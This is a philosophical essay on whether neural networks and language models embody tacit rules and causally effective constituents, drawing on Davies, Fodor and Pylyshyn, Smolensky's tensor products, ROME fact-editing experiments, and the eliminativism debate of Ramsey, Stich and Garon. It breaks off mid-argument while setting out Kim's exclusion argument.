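Davies's remaining condition, *syntactic structure*, requires the inputs that fit the pattern to share a physical property that engages the mechanism. In the toy network, a unit that switched on for every prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and for no others, would meet this condition.

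Taken literally, the definition of causal systematicity is too easy to satisfy. Even the adding machine with the table meets it, because all 100 of its answers pass through the same printer. What the mechanism does must also correspond to the pattern, and one can check this by altering the mechanism. A broken printer smudges the answers, whereas the worn wheel makes them one too high, as a slightly different rule for counting would.

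A mechanism can also correspond to a different pattern from the one the theorist has in mind. Budding describes an image classifier that Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues studied in 2019. It recognised horses by a watermark on the horse pictures in its training set. If one mechanism detected the watermark, it was a common factor in all the correct answers the classifier reached this way, but the rule it embodied was about watermarks. To discover this, someone has to test the classifier on a picture of a horse without the watermark, or on a picture with the watermark but no horse.

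### Inputs that shift with context

Davies denied that networks with distributed representations could meet his conditions. Put in terms of Budding's example, his argument runs as follows:

1. A tacit rule about coffee requires one mechanism that handles every input about coffee.
2. One mechanism can handle all these inputs only if they share a physical property that engages it.
3. In a distributed network the pattern for "coffee" shifts with its context, as the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had emphasised, so "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" contain different patterns.
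4. So the inputs share no such property, no single mechanism handles them, and the network has no tacit rule about coffee.

The last step assumes that patterns can share a property only if they share a part, but patterns with no part common to all of them can switch on the same unit in a network. Suppose a unit has three incoming connections, each with a weight of 1, and switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches 2. The patterns (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) all switch it on, although no single input is active in all three. Each pattern gives a weighted sum of 2, and everything that depends on this unit can respond to them in the same way.

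Davies's condition still excludes the adding table, but it doesn't exclude distributed networks as such. In the table, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both lead to cells that contain 8, but no part of the table detects what the two sums have in common, so an engineer has to change each cell separately. In the small network, one unit detects what the three patterns have in common, so she can change the response to all three by raising that unit's threshold to 3. The condition is therefore not trivial, even though any inputs that produce the same answer share the property of producing it.

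Davies also applied the condition to thought, which he argued is causally systematic. He inferred that the states thought starts from have syntactic structure, which leads back towards Fodor's language of thought. The philosopher Jürgen Schröder replied in 1998 that a property can be syntactic in Davies's sense without amounting to a language, and that Davies's argument that thought is causally systematic assumed its conclusion.

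Schröder also objected that Davies's criterion puts a distributed network in the same class as a look-up table because, by that criterion, neither has a common mechanism. This is odd, since the same weights in a distributed network help produce many answers. Schröder proposed modifying the account using the idea that several dispositions can have one physical basis. For example, the free electrons in a copper wire explain why it conducts both electricity and heat. Similarly, one set of weights might be the basis for both adding "-ed" to regular verbs and changing "sing" to "sang".

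He also distinguished whether a rule is psychologically real from whether that rule has effects on its own. A network might embody both verb rules in one set of weights, with no part belonging to just one of them. Wright had allowed for something similar, since he saw no reason to expect axioms to match physical states one to one. If they are right, failing to find a separate mechanism for a rule doesn't prove that the rule is absent. But someone who claims the rule is there needs more evidence than outputs that fit it. They might, for instance, predict how further training on regular verbs would affect the irregular ones.

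In *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990), the philosopher Andy Clark described two pictures of how a classical theory of a skill might relate to a network that has the skill. In the "Newtonian" picture, which he took from Smolensky, the theory describes an idealised subset of what the network does, but the network does not embody the theory even tacitly. In the "rogue" picture, the network contains two systems, or two aspects of one system, and one of them does embody the theory. A rogue network for English verbs might contain a mechanism for adding "-ed" and a separate memory for exceptions. An experimenter can look for such a mechanism if the rogue picture is right, but if the Newtonian picture is right, she should expect the rule to fail wherever the idealisation does.

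### Nearby inputs in language models

Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge. She keeps Davies's requirements of semantic description and causal systematicity but relaxes the one about syntactic structure. Inputs with similar meanings need not share an identical property, as long as the model maps them to nearby points in a space of activations and their nearness leads to similar processing. She says the *embedding layer* plays this role. It turns each word into a vector (a list of numbers), and words with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors.

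For single words, this concession to Davies is larger than it needs to be. A transformer's embedding layer gives a token the same vector wherever it occurs, apart from a position signal that some models add. So "coffee" meets even Davies's strict condition at that layer, and its vectors start to vary with context only in later layers, as attention heads bring in information from the surrounding text. Whole phrases are a harder case, because phrases such as "the Eiffel Tower" and "the iron tower on the Champ de Mars" have few tokens in common. If the model represents them similarly, it must do so in later layers.

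Nearness between vectors is also not enough. "Paris" and "Berlin" both name European capitals and should have fairly similar vectors, yet a model has to answer questions about them differently. A mechanism for a rule has to respond to the differences that matter to the rule and no others, and distance alone doesn't show which differences matter. Budding grants that it is hard to confirm that similar inputs take the same path through a model. Her main evidence that they do is indirect and comes from experiments that edit facts.

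### How to move the Eiffel Tower

Kevin Meng and colleagues ran those experiments in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first used a method called *causal tracing* to try to find where a model stores a fact. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", corrupted its activations so that it no longer answered "Paris", and then restored activations to their original values until it did. Activations of MLP layers in the middle of the model were among those that did most to bring the answer back.

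Meng and colleagues treated such a layer as a memory that a key unlocks. At the last token of "Eiffel Tower", a vector k for the tower enters part of the layer, and the weights turn it into a vector v that carries what the model has stored about the tower. If the grid of weights is W, then Wk = v. Their editing method, *rank-one model editing* or ROME, changes W so that the same key yields a new vector v*, which they chose so as to make the model answer "Rome". The simplest edit of this kind is

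W′ = W + (v* − v)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

and for any other key x the edited weights give

W′x = Wx + (v* − v)(kᵀx / kᵀk)

The last fraction measures how much x overlaps with k. It is 1 when x is k, so the output is exactly v*. A paraphrase whose key has an overlap of 0.9 gets nine-tenths of the change, and a key at right angles to k gets none. ROME uses a refined version of this formula that takes the layer's other keys into account, to change their outputs less.

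Meng and colleagues then tested the edited model for *generalisation*, meaning whether the new answer also appeared for paraphrases of the original prompt, and *specificity*, meaning whether answers about other subjects stayed the same. One of their measures was fairly lenient, since it counted an edit as a success if the new answer became more probable than the old one.

Budding reports high generalisation and relatively high specificity, though neither was perfect. She interprets this as evidence that the MLP layer contains something like a causal common factor for each fact, because a single edit changed the answers to many prompts about the tower and to few about anything else. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, changing one should not have changed its answers to paraphrases. She calls the evidence preliminary, partly because it comes from GPT-J, an early language model.

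### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) replicated the results and then found that edits in other places worked about as well. The place where causal tracing located a fact did not predict where an edit would succeed.

The formula for the edit helps explain how this can happen. The edit requires a key that the paraphrases roughly share and a path from the edited layer to the output, but v need not have contained anything about Paris. Suppose a mechanic wants the adding machine with the table to print 9 for 3 + 5. He can change the stored 8, or he can leave it alone and fit a part in front of the printer that substitutes a 9 whenever someone enters 3 and 5. Either change works, but he can't learn from the added part's success where the machine stored the 8.

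A successful edit is still evidence that paraphrases produce similar keys at the edited layer, because otherwise the new answer would not have carried over to them. By that layer, the model has brought different wordings together into a state that later layers can respond to in the same way. This supports Budding on the shared property, which Davies thought networks lacked, but gives less support to her claim that one mechanism stored the original fact.

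Budding concedes that causal tracing may not locate common factors reliably. She suggests that a fact may be spread over several layers, some of which duplicate the work of others. A mechanism spread out in this way can still be a single mechanism. But an experimenter who claims to have found one should be able to disable all of it and remove the fact from every answer that uses it, which is harder than inserting a new fact.

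Later studies tested whether editing a fact in a model also changes what follows from that fact. Budding mentions a model that, after an edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, wrote of passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. Such consistency proved unreliable. Zexuan Zhong and colleagues built MQuAKE (2023), a test whose questions combine an edited fact with others. For example, a model edited to name a new British prime minister should also give a new answer when asked who the prime minister is married to. Edited models could usually repeat the new fact but did very badly on these questions. Roi Cohen and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), also found that edits often failed to change related facts. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than the editing methods they tested.

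### Whether a stored fact is a rule

Budding uses "semantic rules" broadly, to mean representations of facts or other propositions that play a causal role in a model's behaviour. By that definition, "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" is a rule. Hahn and Chater would probably have put it in what they called a memory bank, since it covers only one tower. The fact applies to many prompts, but if they all lead to the word "Paris", it resembles a single table entry that can be looked up under several labels.

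Evans's language suggests a better way to decide. "'a' names John" is also a single fact about one name, but it works as a rule because the state behind it combines with ten predicates to give ten different meanings. A stored location for the tower would work similarly if it helped to produce answers to different questions, such as which country the tower is in, which river runs past it and what language the ticket sellers speak. Changing the stored location to Rome should then change all of these answers to match. This test applies Davies's evidence from revision to a language model, and it is much stricter than checking that a paraphrase gets the same answer. The results on combined questions suggest that the edits mostly fail it, though the editing may be at fault, since the model's original fact may have been better connected than the one the experimenters inserted.

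Davies's definition can't settle this alone, because it makes a mechanism systematic only relative to a pattern, and the theorist chooses the pattern. Even a single cell of the adding table is a common factor whenever someone enters 3 and 5. If the pattern is "prompts about the Eiffel Tower", a separate store for each landmark is enough. If it is "questions about where a landmark is", one mechanism would have to serve every landmark, whatever the answer. An edit to one fact counts as a success if it has high specificity, meaning that it leaves other facts unchanged. But high specificity is no evidence of a shared mechanism, because altering a step that all the landmarks shared should also change the answers for the Brandenburg Gate.

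## Whether symbols spread over many units can be causes

A rule needs something to operate on. A mechanism that works out who is in love from sentences of the form "X loves Y" has to answer "John" for "John loves Mary" and "Mary" for "Mary loves John". In a classical machine, each name is a separate string of symbols, which a circuit can copy or compare. In a distributed representation, the whole sentence may be one pattern across all the units, with no units reserved for either name. It is then unclear whether the names can affect what the network does.

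### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main objection to networks began with what they called the *systematicity* of human thought. Nobody seems able to think that John loves Mary without also being able to think that Mary loves John. Systematicity covers inference too. Lormand's *Connectionist Languages of Thought* (1991) gives the example that nobody can infer P&Q from P&Q&R without also being able to infer P from P&Q.

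A classical machine that can represent "John loves Mary" can also represent "Mary loves John", because it has a symbol for each word and a way of combining the symbols. Each symbol is a *constituent*, a part of the representation that itself stands for something. If a network instead has one unit for each whole thought, nothing in its design ensures that it has a unit for the second thought whenever it has one for the first. An engineer could add the missing unit, but she would have to do the same for every other such pair of thoughts.

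Lormand considers whether evolution could do the engineer's job. It might for an insect with only four thoughts: that warm food, cold food, warm water or cold water is near. The insect could be born with all four units. But people have vast numbers of thoughts, which differ from person to person, so they can't all be innate. Other philosophers, including Evans, held that states count as thoughts only if they are systematic. Lormand answers that this wouldn't explain why people have so many thoughts, rather than states that fall short of being thoughts only because they aren't systematic.

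*Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) states the dilemma that the argument poses for connectionists. If networks can't explain systematicity, they fail as a theory of how the mind works. If they explain it by implementing a classical machine, they offer no alternative to one. In the second case, a psychologist could treat the network much as a programmer treats the circuits that run a program.

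The argument has a gap, though. Lormand points out that Fodor and Pylyshyn extended it from single units to distributed patterns in one sentence of a footnote. They assumed that each thought would have its own group of units. But two patterns can share the same units, so a network with the units for one thought may already have the units for the other. This doesn't explain why a network that can produce one pattern can also produce the other.

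### Binding names to roles

Smolensky offered an explanation called *tensor product binding*. He described a structure as a set of roles, such as agent and patient (the one who loves and the one who is loved), with a *filler* for each role. Every filler and every role has its own vector. The network represents the structure by the sum

filler₁ ⊗ role₁ + filler₂ ⊗ role₂ + …

The symbol ⊗ stands for the *tensor product*, which multiplies every number in the first vector by every number in the second. If each vector has two numbers, the result is a grid of four products, each of which can be the activation of one unit.

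Let John be (1, 0), Mary (0, 1), agent (1, 1) and patient (1, −1). The verb is the same in both sentences, so we can leave it out. For "John loves Mary", the grids are:

```
John ⊗ agent      Mary ⊗ patient      John loves Mary
   1   1              0   0               1   1
   0   0       +      1  −1       =       1  −1
```

For "Mary loves John", they are:

```
Mary ⊗ agent      John ⊗ patient      Mary loves John
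   0   0              1  −1               1  −1
   1   1       +      0   0       =       1   1
```

Multiplying the grid by (½, ½) recovers the agent. This means halving the numbers in each row and adding them. For "John loves Mary", the top row gives ½ + ½ = 1 and the bottom row gives ½ − ½ = 0, so the result is (1, 0), or John. For "Mary loves John", the rows give 0 and 1, so the result is Mary. This works because (½, ½) yields 1 when multiplied by the agent vector and 0 when multiplied by the patient vector. Multiplying by (½, −½) recovers the patient in the same way. A network can recover the agent with two further units, each connected to one row by weights of ½.

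The network can also swap the two people in one step. Reversing the sign of the right-hand column turns the grid for "John loves Mary" into the grid for "Mary loves John". This works for any pair of names, whatever their vectors, and the network doesn't have to recover either name first. Tetzlaff (2006), in *Bee-ing There*, a dissertation on honeybee navigation, shows where such a step comes from. One matrix of weights extracts the agent and another puts it back as the patient. A second pair of matrices extracts the patient and puts it back as the agent. Multiplying the matrices in each pair and adding the two products gives a single matrix, which in this example leaves the left-hand column unchanged and reverses the sign of the right-hand one.

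Smolensky's scheme handles more complex structures by using structures as fillers, though each further level of nesting needs more units. It requires the role vectors to be independent, which for two roles means that neither is a multiple of the other. Given that, his account of systematicity resembles the classical one, because a network that can combine these names and roles into one sentence has the vectors it needs for the sentence with the names swapped.

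### Constituents that aren't there

The example so far makes it too easy to find the constituents. Because John is (1, 0) and Mary is (0, 1), everything about John is in the top row and everything about Mary is in the bottom one. Suppose instead that John is (1, 1) and Mary is (1, −1):

```
John ⊗ agent      Mary ⊗ patient      John loves Mary
   1   1              1  −1               2   0
   1   1       +     −1   1       =       0   2
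```

Multiplying the last grid by (½, ½) gives (1, 1), so the network can still recover John. But each constituent on its own would activate all four units, and two of them are at zero in the sum, so neither of the first two patterns occurs anywhere in the network.

Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin based their 1990 objection to Smolensky on this feature of his scheme. As Aydede (1997), in *Language of Thought: The Connectionist Contribution*, reports, they stipulated that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if "the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened". To token an expression is to produce a physical instance of it. The word "John" meets this condition, since nobody can write "John loves Mary" without writing "John". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

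1. A classical machine can explain systematicity because its processes respond to constituents.
2. A process can respond to constituents only if they are physically present, since something that isn't there can't cause anything.
3. A network can produce the tensor product pattern for a sentence without producing the patterns for its constituents.
4. So the constituents in Smolensky's scheme cause nothing, and he has not given a causal explanation of systematicity.

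Tetzlaff defends this argument, and the exchange of names shows why it is attractive. Smolensky derives the step by taking out each name and putting it into the other role, but the network only reverses the signs of two numbers. In Tetzlaff's view, the names are part of the mathematics that explains why the step works, but they do not help cause what happens.

Another problem is deciding which constituents to count. Many pairs of grids add up to the last grid above, just as many pairs of numbers add up to 5. In one such pair, the first grid has a single 2 in its top left corner and the second has a single 2 in its bottom right corner. A critic can ask why John and Mary, rather than these two grids, should be the real constituents.

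### Smolensky's chord and van Gelder's distinction

Smolensky compared the constituents to the notes of a chord. Their sound waves combine into a single complex wave, yet the ear can pick out each note. The philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson gave the example of a chord recorded on a single track of magnetic tape. Tetzlaff objects that the tape doesn't contain a separate pattern for each note. It would have if someone had recorded the notes separately, but he agrees with Fodor and McLaughlin that something that would have existed only in other circumstances can't have effects now.

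Tetzlaff accepts that the notes in the air have effects, because waves pass through one another and keep their own properties. He denies that the same is true of vectors, because a network can produce the pattern for a sentence without ever producing the patterns for its parts. He adds that if the constituents were always present, tensor products would be classical representations after all. The comparison with notes would then show that the constituents in Smolensky's account are causes, but the account would no longer offer an alternative to classical machines.

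A listener hears the notes of a chord, rather than some other set of waves with the same sum, because different places in the inner ear respond to different frequencies. Similarly, the weights of ½ make the network's next units respond to the agent, even if other pairs of grids would give the same activations. In a second network with the same four activations but different weights after them, the agent might have no effect on behaviour.

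In 1990 Tim van Gelder answered Fodor and Pylyshyn with another defence of networks. He distinguished two kinds of *compositionality*, the property of being built from meaningful parts. In *concatenative* compositionality, the whole physically contains its parts, as a written sentence contains its words. *Functional* compositionality requires only "general, effective and reliable processes" (quoted in Lormand) for producing the whole from its parts and getting the parts back.

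Whole numbers can illustrate the difference. If John is 1 and Mary is 3, a sentence can be represented by 2 raised to the agent's number, times 3 raised to the patient's number. "John loves Mary" is then 2¹ × 3³ = 54, and "Mary loves John" is 2³ × 3¹ = 24. The numeral "54" contains neither a 1 nor a 3, but we can recover the agent by counting how many times 2 divides the number. Two divides 54 once, so the agent is John, and divides 24 three times, so the agent is Mary.

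Smolensky and van Gelder reject different premises of Fodor and McLaughlin's argument. Smolensky denies the third premise because he thinks the constituents are present in the sum, as notes are in a chord. Van Gelder allows them to be absent, so he has to deny the second premise, that a process can respond only to constituents that are present.

Van Gelder's position is better. An absent pattern has no effects, but John's being the agent is a fact about four units that *are* present. When two children sit equally far from the middle of a seesaw, the difference between their weights determines which way it tips. The difference isn't a further object on the seesaw, yet changing it can tip the seesaw the other way. Tetzlaff mentions defenders of networks who argue similarly that what matters is whether the *fact* that a vector has certain constituents has effects. Tetzlaff rejects this defence,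 but the network with weights of ½ seems to be a clear case of such a fact having effects. Changing the agent from John to Mary changes what the next two units do, and the effect goes through the same four weights whoever the agent is.

Functional compositionality does not guarantee this. A machine could represent sentences by numbers such as 54 and 24 and still store a separate answer for each. A mathematician could recover the agent from every number, even though no part of the machine does so. Davies would require a causal common factor that responds to the agent in every sentence. The weights of ½ meet this requirement. If an engineer changes those from the right-hand column to −½, the network names the patient as the agent in every sentence it can represent.

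### Whether such a network is classical after all

Aydede thinks both sides put too much weight on whether a representation's parts are physically present in it. Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition of a classical architecture requires structured representations and processes that respond causally to that structure, but it doesn't require the parts to be physically realised in any particular way. Aydede concludes that a network that meets this definition has a language of thought, even if its sentences don't physically contain their words. He leaves open whether any network had met it.

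Lormand requires more of a language of thought. A complex symbol must literally have other symbols as parts, in space or in time, so he grants that van Gelder's representations are not classical. But he argues that a network would have to turn them back into classical ones to reason. He imagines little men in the head who write sentences on blackboards and, when the boards fill up, replace each sentence with a simple abbreviation. To apply the general rule "if I want some X and there is some in container Y, find container Y", they must first expand the abbreviations to see what X and Y are. Otherwise they would need a separate instruction for each case, such as coffee in cups or tea in bags.

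The exchange of names is a counterexample to the claim that general rules always need this expansion. One change of sign applies the rule "swap the agent and the patient" to every pair of names, without the network ever recovering a name. This has also been done in practice. In an experiment that Aydede discusses, the philosopher David Chalmers trained a network to turn compressed representations of active sentences directly into representations of passive ones. Lormand's point is stronger for rules like the one about containers, which compare a part of one representation with a part of another. The obvious way to do this is to recover both parts first, and once two units hold (1, 0) on their own, a pattern that stands for John is physically present.

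This is partly a dispute about what to call "classical", which may help explain why it lasted. In *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, Guarini used Smolensky's scheme to argue that networks can explain systematicity without implementing a classical machine. *On being systematically connectionist* reported in 1994 that no major defender of the classical view had conceded this in print. Under Aydede's definition, Smolensky's scheme would no longer be an alternative to the classical view, but constituents could still be causes.

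Fodor and McLaughlin also made an objection that does not depend on definitions. They said a theory has to explain why thinkers *must* be systematic, so showing that a network *can* be is not enough. An engineer could give a network tensor products for "John loves Mary" and leave it unable to produce the pattern for "Mary loves John". The objection is fair, but it applies to classical machines too. A programmer can write a grammar that allows "John" only as a subject and "Mary" only as an object. The program will operate on proper constituents but never produce "Mary loves John". Both sides therefore still have to explain why the mechanism treats all names alike.

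### Rules that hold approximately

Smolensky expected real networks to be less tidy than the grids above. In an earlier example, he took a network's representation of a cup with coffee and subtracted its representation of an empty cup. The remainder represented a hot brown liquid with a burnt smell, touching porcelain. The same subtraction would leave granules for a can of coffee, and beans hanging in mid-air for coffee on a tree. He concluded that the network has a family of coffee patterns rather than a single one, so its constituents only approximate classical symbols.

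Lormand thinks Smolensky misdescribed these patterns, and that the first one would stand for a hot brown liquid with a burnt smell in any context. To treat liquid, granules and beans as the same stuff, the network would need something else that responded to all three, and Lormand asks why that wouldn't be an ordinary symbol for coffee. Smolensky's example doesn't rule this out, because it describes only what the patterns contain, not what the rest of the network does with them.

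Smolensky (1988), *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, sets out the general view behind the example. At the lower level, a network satisfies many soft numerical constraints at once, each of which can give way to the others. At a higher level, its behaviour may seem to fit hard rules, but it will usually deviate from them somewhat. Smolensky compared this to physics, where Newton's laws describe medium-sized objects very well but quantum mechanics gives the exact account. Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, quotes Smolensky's hypothesis that such a network has no "complete, formal, and precise" description at the level of concepts.

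A small change to the first example shows how a rule can become approximate. Suppose training leaves the patient vector at (1, −0.8) instead of (1, −1). The grid for "John loves Mary" now has 1 and 1 in its top row and 1 and −0.8 in its bottom row. Multiplying by (½, ½) gives (1, 0.1), which is John with a trace of Mary. If the next layer picks the larger number, the answer is still right. But if Mary filled ten roles in a longer sentence and each added 0.1, her total would reach 1 and tie with John's. The rule "name the agent" describes the network well for short sentences, but predicting its mistakes on long ones requires the vectors' exact values.

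An approximate rule can still guide behaviour. In this network the same weights recover the agent from every sentence, and changing them changes all the answers. The mechanism embodies a rule slightly different from the theorist's rule, "name the agent", as the worn counting wheel did. The comparison with Newton is therefore somewhat misleading, because a planet contains no such mechanism. In another network the theorist's rule might fit only because many unrelated constraints happened to produce the same answers in common cases, and then the comparison would be apt. The two networks can't be distinguished by the size of their errors alone.

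### Constituents in trained networks

For nearly thirty years this debate was mostly about networks designed to use tensor products, or about what networks could do in principle. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues looked for tensor products in networks not designed to contain them. They studied *recurrent neural networks*, or RNNs, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a single vector as they go. In each network, an encoder compressed a sequence of digits into a vector, and a decoder had to reproduce the sequence from that vector.

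McCoy and colleagues chose a set of roles, such as positions counted from the left or places in a tree. They then trained a second network to find filler and role vectors whose tensor products summed to an approximation of the first network's encodings. A close match would show only a correspondence, so they also gave the decoder the approximation in place of the original vector and checked whether it still produced the right digits. With suitable roles, it did so very reliably, which suggests that the decoder did not need whatever the approximation left out.

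The results for language were weaker. McCoy and colleagues also examined four models that turn sentences into vectors, and found that they could imitate them fairly well with a *bag of words*, which gives every word the same role. In the first example above, a bag of words would represent both sentences as John plus Mary, or (1, 1), which loses who loved whom. More elaborate roles improved the match only slightly. McCoy and colleagues suggested that the usual training tasks for such models may not be enough to produce robust structure.

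Replacing a whole vector doesn't show that each constituent has its own effect. Paul Soulos and colleagues tested the effects of individual constituents in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2020). Their network translated commands in SCAN, a small artificial language in which "jump twice" means two jumps. They trained a second network to discover roles that fitted the encodings, rather than choosing the roles themselves. They then subtracted the tensor product for one word in its role from a command's encoding, added the product for another word in the same role, and ran the decoder. The output changed as their analysis predicted.

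On the first grid for "John loves Mary", the same operation would subtract John ⊗ agent and add Mary ⊗ agent. This leaves 0 and 0 in the top row and 2 and 0 in the bottom row. Multiplying by (½, ½) and by (½, −½) gives Mary both times, as it should for "Mary loves Mary". Fodor and McLaughlin could still say that no pattern for John was in the network before the change. But an experimenter who makes this change can predict the new output, which is hard to explain if the decoder doesn't respond to the John and Mary parts.

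It doesn't follow that the network was systematic. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who created SCAN, had found that recurrent networks did very badly on commands such as "jump twice" if "jump" had appeared only by itself in training. The networks had learned "walk twice" and "run twice", so a person in their position would have understood the new command easily. This partly supports Fodor and McLaughlin's complaint about necessity. Training can produce constituents that work for the combinations it covers without producing a mechanism that accepts every new word.

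Trained networks do not always store constituents in a form that fixed weights can separate. Róbert Csordás and colleagues, in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), trained recurrent networks to repeat a sequence. Larger networks stored the items along separate directions, but the smallest used a different magnitude for each position. Such a network might, for example, store the first item at full strength, the second at a tenth of that and the third at a hundredth, much as the digits of 3.72 share one number. In Smolensky's terms, each role is then a single number. Any two such roles are multiples of each other, so no fixed set of weights can recover one item and cancel the rest. The network has to process the largest item first, then what remains. Csordás and colleagues could still change individual items once they had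 worked out the scale for each position, though they would have missed these items if they had looked only for separate directions.

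## Whether a rule can be a cause when the weights already are

If an experimenter changes one stored item in a network and correctly predicts the new output, that is good evidence that the item affects the network's behaviour. Two arguments from the philosophy of mind cast doubt on this. The first is that no single item in a distributed network has effects of its own, because the same weights store all the items. The second is that the weights and activations are enough to produce every output, which leaves no causal role for a rule.

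### Sixteen facts, then seventeen

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, trained a small network, Network A, to judge whether sentences about animals were true. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. The input for "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111, with the first eight digits standing for dogs and the last eight for having fur. They trained the network by backpropagation on ten true and six false propositions until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. Given two new sentences, it correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales". They then trained Network B in the same way on the same 16 propositions plus "Fish have eggs".

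Their target was the everyday view that a person can gain or lose one belief while keeping the rest, and that a belief can affect what the person thinks or does on one occasion but not on another. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he infers that the butler is lying. People assume there is a fact about whether he used his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

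Ramsey and colleagues argued as follows:

1. Everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate states, each of which may or may not play a part in a given inference.
2. In Network A, many weights and units take part in each answer, and each of them helps to encode many propositions.
3. So it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of "Dogs have fur" played a part in a given answer.
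4. So if networks like this are the best models of human memory, people have no beliefs.

They defended only this conditional conclusion and left open how human memory works. They used Network B to illustrate the third step. Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and nobody could identify which part stored "Fish have eggs".

The comparison between Network A and Network B is weaker than it looks because Network B was trained separately, rather than made by adding a fact to Network A. Separately trained networks can differ throughout even when they have learned the same facts.

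The second step also needs care, because a weight contributes nothing when its input unit is at 0. In their code, the seventh and eighth input units are on only for sentences about dogs. Cutting the eight connections from those two units would not change the answers to the ten training propositions about cats and fish. But the same eight weights affect all six propositions about dogs, so cutting them doesn't isolate "Dogs have fur". Those weights are more like the state that Evans described for the name "a", which contributes to every sentence containing it.

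Holism is a weaker argument against rules as causes than against single facts as causes. A mechanism that embodies a rule should take part in every answer the rule covers, as the counting wheel takes part in all 100 sums. The argument matters when a network could have reached an answer in more than one way. For example, it might have produced "walked" either through a general mechanism for adding "-ed" or from a memory of that verb.

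### Two items in the same two weights

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepted that Network A has no separate part for each proposition, but denied that its representations of propositions therefore have no effects. That conclusion would follow only if a representation had to be a separate part to cause anything, and Ramsey and colleagues gave no argument for this.

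A network with just two weights shows that she was right about the inference. Suppose it has to output 4 for the input (1, 1) and 2 for the input (1, −1). Weights of 3 and 1 will do, because 3 + 1 = 4 and 3 − 1 = 2. Both weights take part in both answers. But the pair of weights is also a sum:

(3, 1) = (2, 2) + (1, −1)

The pair (2, 2) on its own gives 4 for the first input and 0 for the second, while (1, −1) gives 0 for the first and 2 for the second. To change the first answer to 6, an engineer replaces (2, 2) with (3, 3), which makes the weights 4 and 2. This changes both weights, but the second answer is still 2. It also makes sense to ask which pair produced a given answer, because the other pair contributed exactly zero.

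The trick depends on the two inputs being at right angles. Network A's inputs overlap and pass through a hidden layer, so its items may not be as cleanly separable. But shared weights alone don't rule out separating them.

Forster and Saidel's *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* also gives a worked counterexample to the idea that whenever the units and connections encoding one representation are active, every other representation encoded in them must be active too. Ramsey replied that the parts of their model with separate effects were not truly distributed. He could say the same about the two-weight network, whose items have separate directions but not separate weights. But if "distributed" excludes separate directions, we would have to investigate a trained network to find out whether it is distributed.

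Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a network like theirs might contain a hidden code with a separate state for each proposition, and that discovering one would seriously undermine their argument. They thought critics had to show that such a code was likely. To show this in Network A, an experimenter would need to find a component, possibly spread over many weights, whose removal made the network lose "Dogs have fur" but keep the other 15 propositions. She would also need to show that the component contributed to some answers and not to others. Retraining the network with one answer reversed would prove little, because training might produce a new arrangement from which she could learn nothing about the old one.

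They had already rejected one candidate for the code, the pattern across the four hidden units, which for "Dogs have fur" was (21, 75, 73, 12). A person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it, whereas the pattern exists only while the network processes the sentence. This is a fair objection to treating the pattern as a lasting belief, but not to treating a pattern as a step in applying a rule, since a count or a carried digit only has to last until the sum is done.

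### Clouseau without the train

Andy Clark proposed a way to tell which beliefs are causes without finding a separate part of the network for each one. Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?* describes Clark's example of someone who sees a car crash and dials 999. He would not have dialled if he hadn't believed there had been a crash, but he would have dialled even if he hadn't believed that cats have fur. So the belief about the crash caused the call and the belief about cats didn't, however the network stores them.

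Stich replied with an example in which Clouseau reaches a conclusion by relying on his belief about the train. If Clouseau had lacked that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then fail to identify the belief about the train as the cause.

An experimenter could get around this problem by disabling the belief about the hotel and then removing the one about the train. But she would need to access each belief separately, which Ramsey and colleagues denied was possible in a distributed network. Clark's test can therefore avoid the search for separable states only in easy cases like the car crash.

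Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, reports that Clark went further in his later book *Associative Engines* and denied that everyday psychology needs beliefs to be "straightforwardly causally potent". Clark instead required that a believer be able to recognise her own past mistakes in applying a concept and have conscious experiences involving it. Stich objected that his cat probably couldn't recognise such mistakes, though his family would insist that the cat had beliefs. Clark's account protects ordinary talk about belief by giving up the claim that matters for rules in networks, which is that a particular inner state affects the output.

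Egan kept that claim, arguing that a state can be a cause in one science even if it is not a useful unit in the science below. Her example was the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, whose chemical structure she thought was unlikely to have special significance for biochemists. The example is a poor one, because biochemists had traced the disease to one changed amino acid in haemoglobin in the 1950s. Her general point doesn't depend on it, but the philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued against causes of this kind.

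### Kim's exclusion argument

Suppose a network controls a fan. Each of its four hidden units is connected to a sensor in one corner of a room, and switches on when that corner is above 25°C. Each unit has a connection of weight 1 to the output unit, which starts the fan if the weighted sum is at least 2. We can call the network's state "too hot" when at least two hidden units are on. Eleven of the 16 possible patterns realise this state, including 1100 and 0111. One afternoon two corners warm up, the pattern becomes 1100 and the fan starts.

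Kim's argument was about minds and brains. With activations and weights in place of brain states, it runs roughly like this:

1. The pattern 1100, together with the weights and the threshold, is sufficient for the fan to start.
2. The network cannot enter or leave the state "too hot" without some change in its activations.
3. "Too hot" is not the same thing as 1100, because ten other patterns also realise it.
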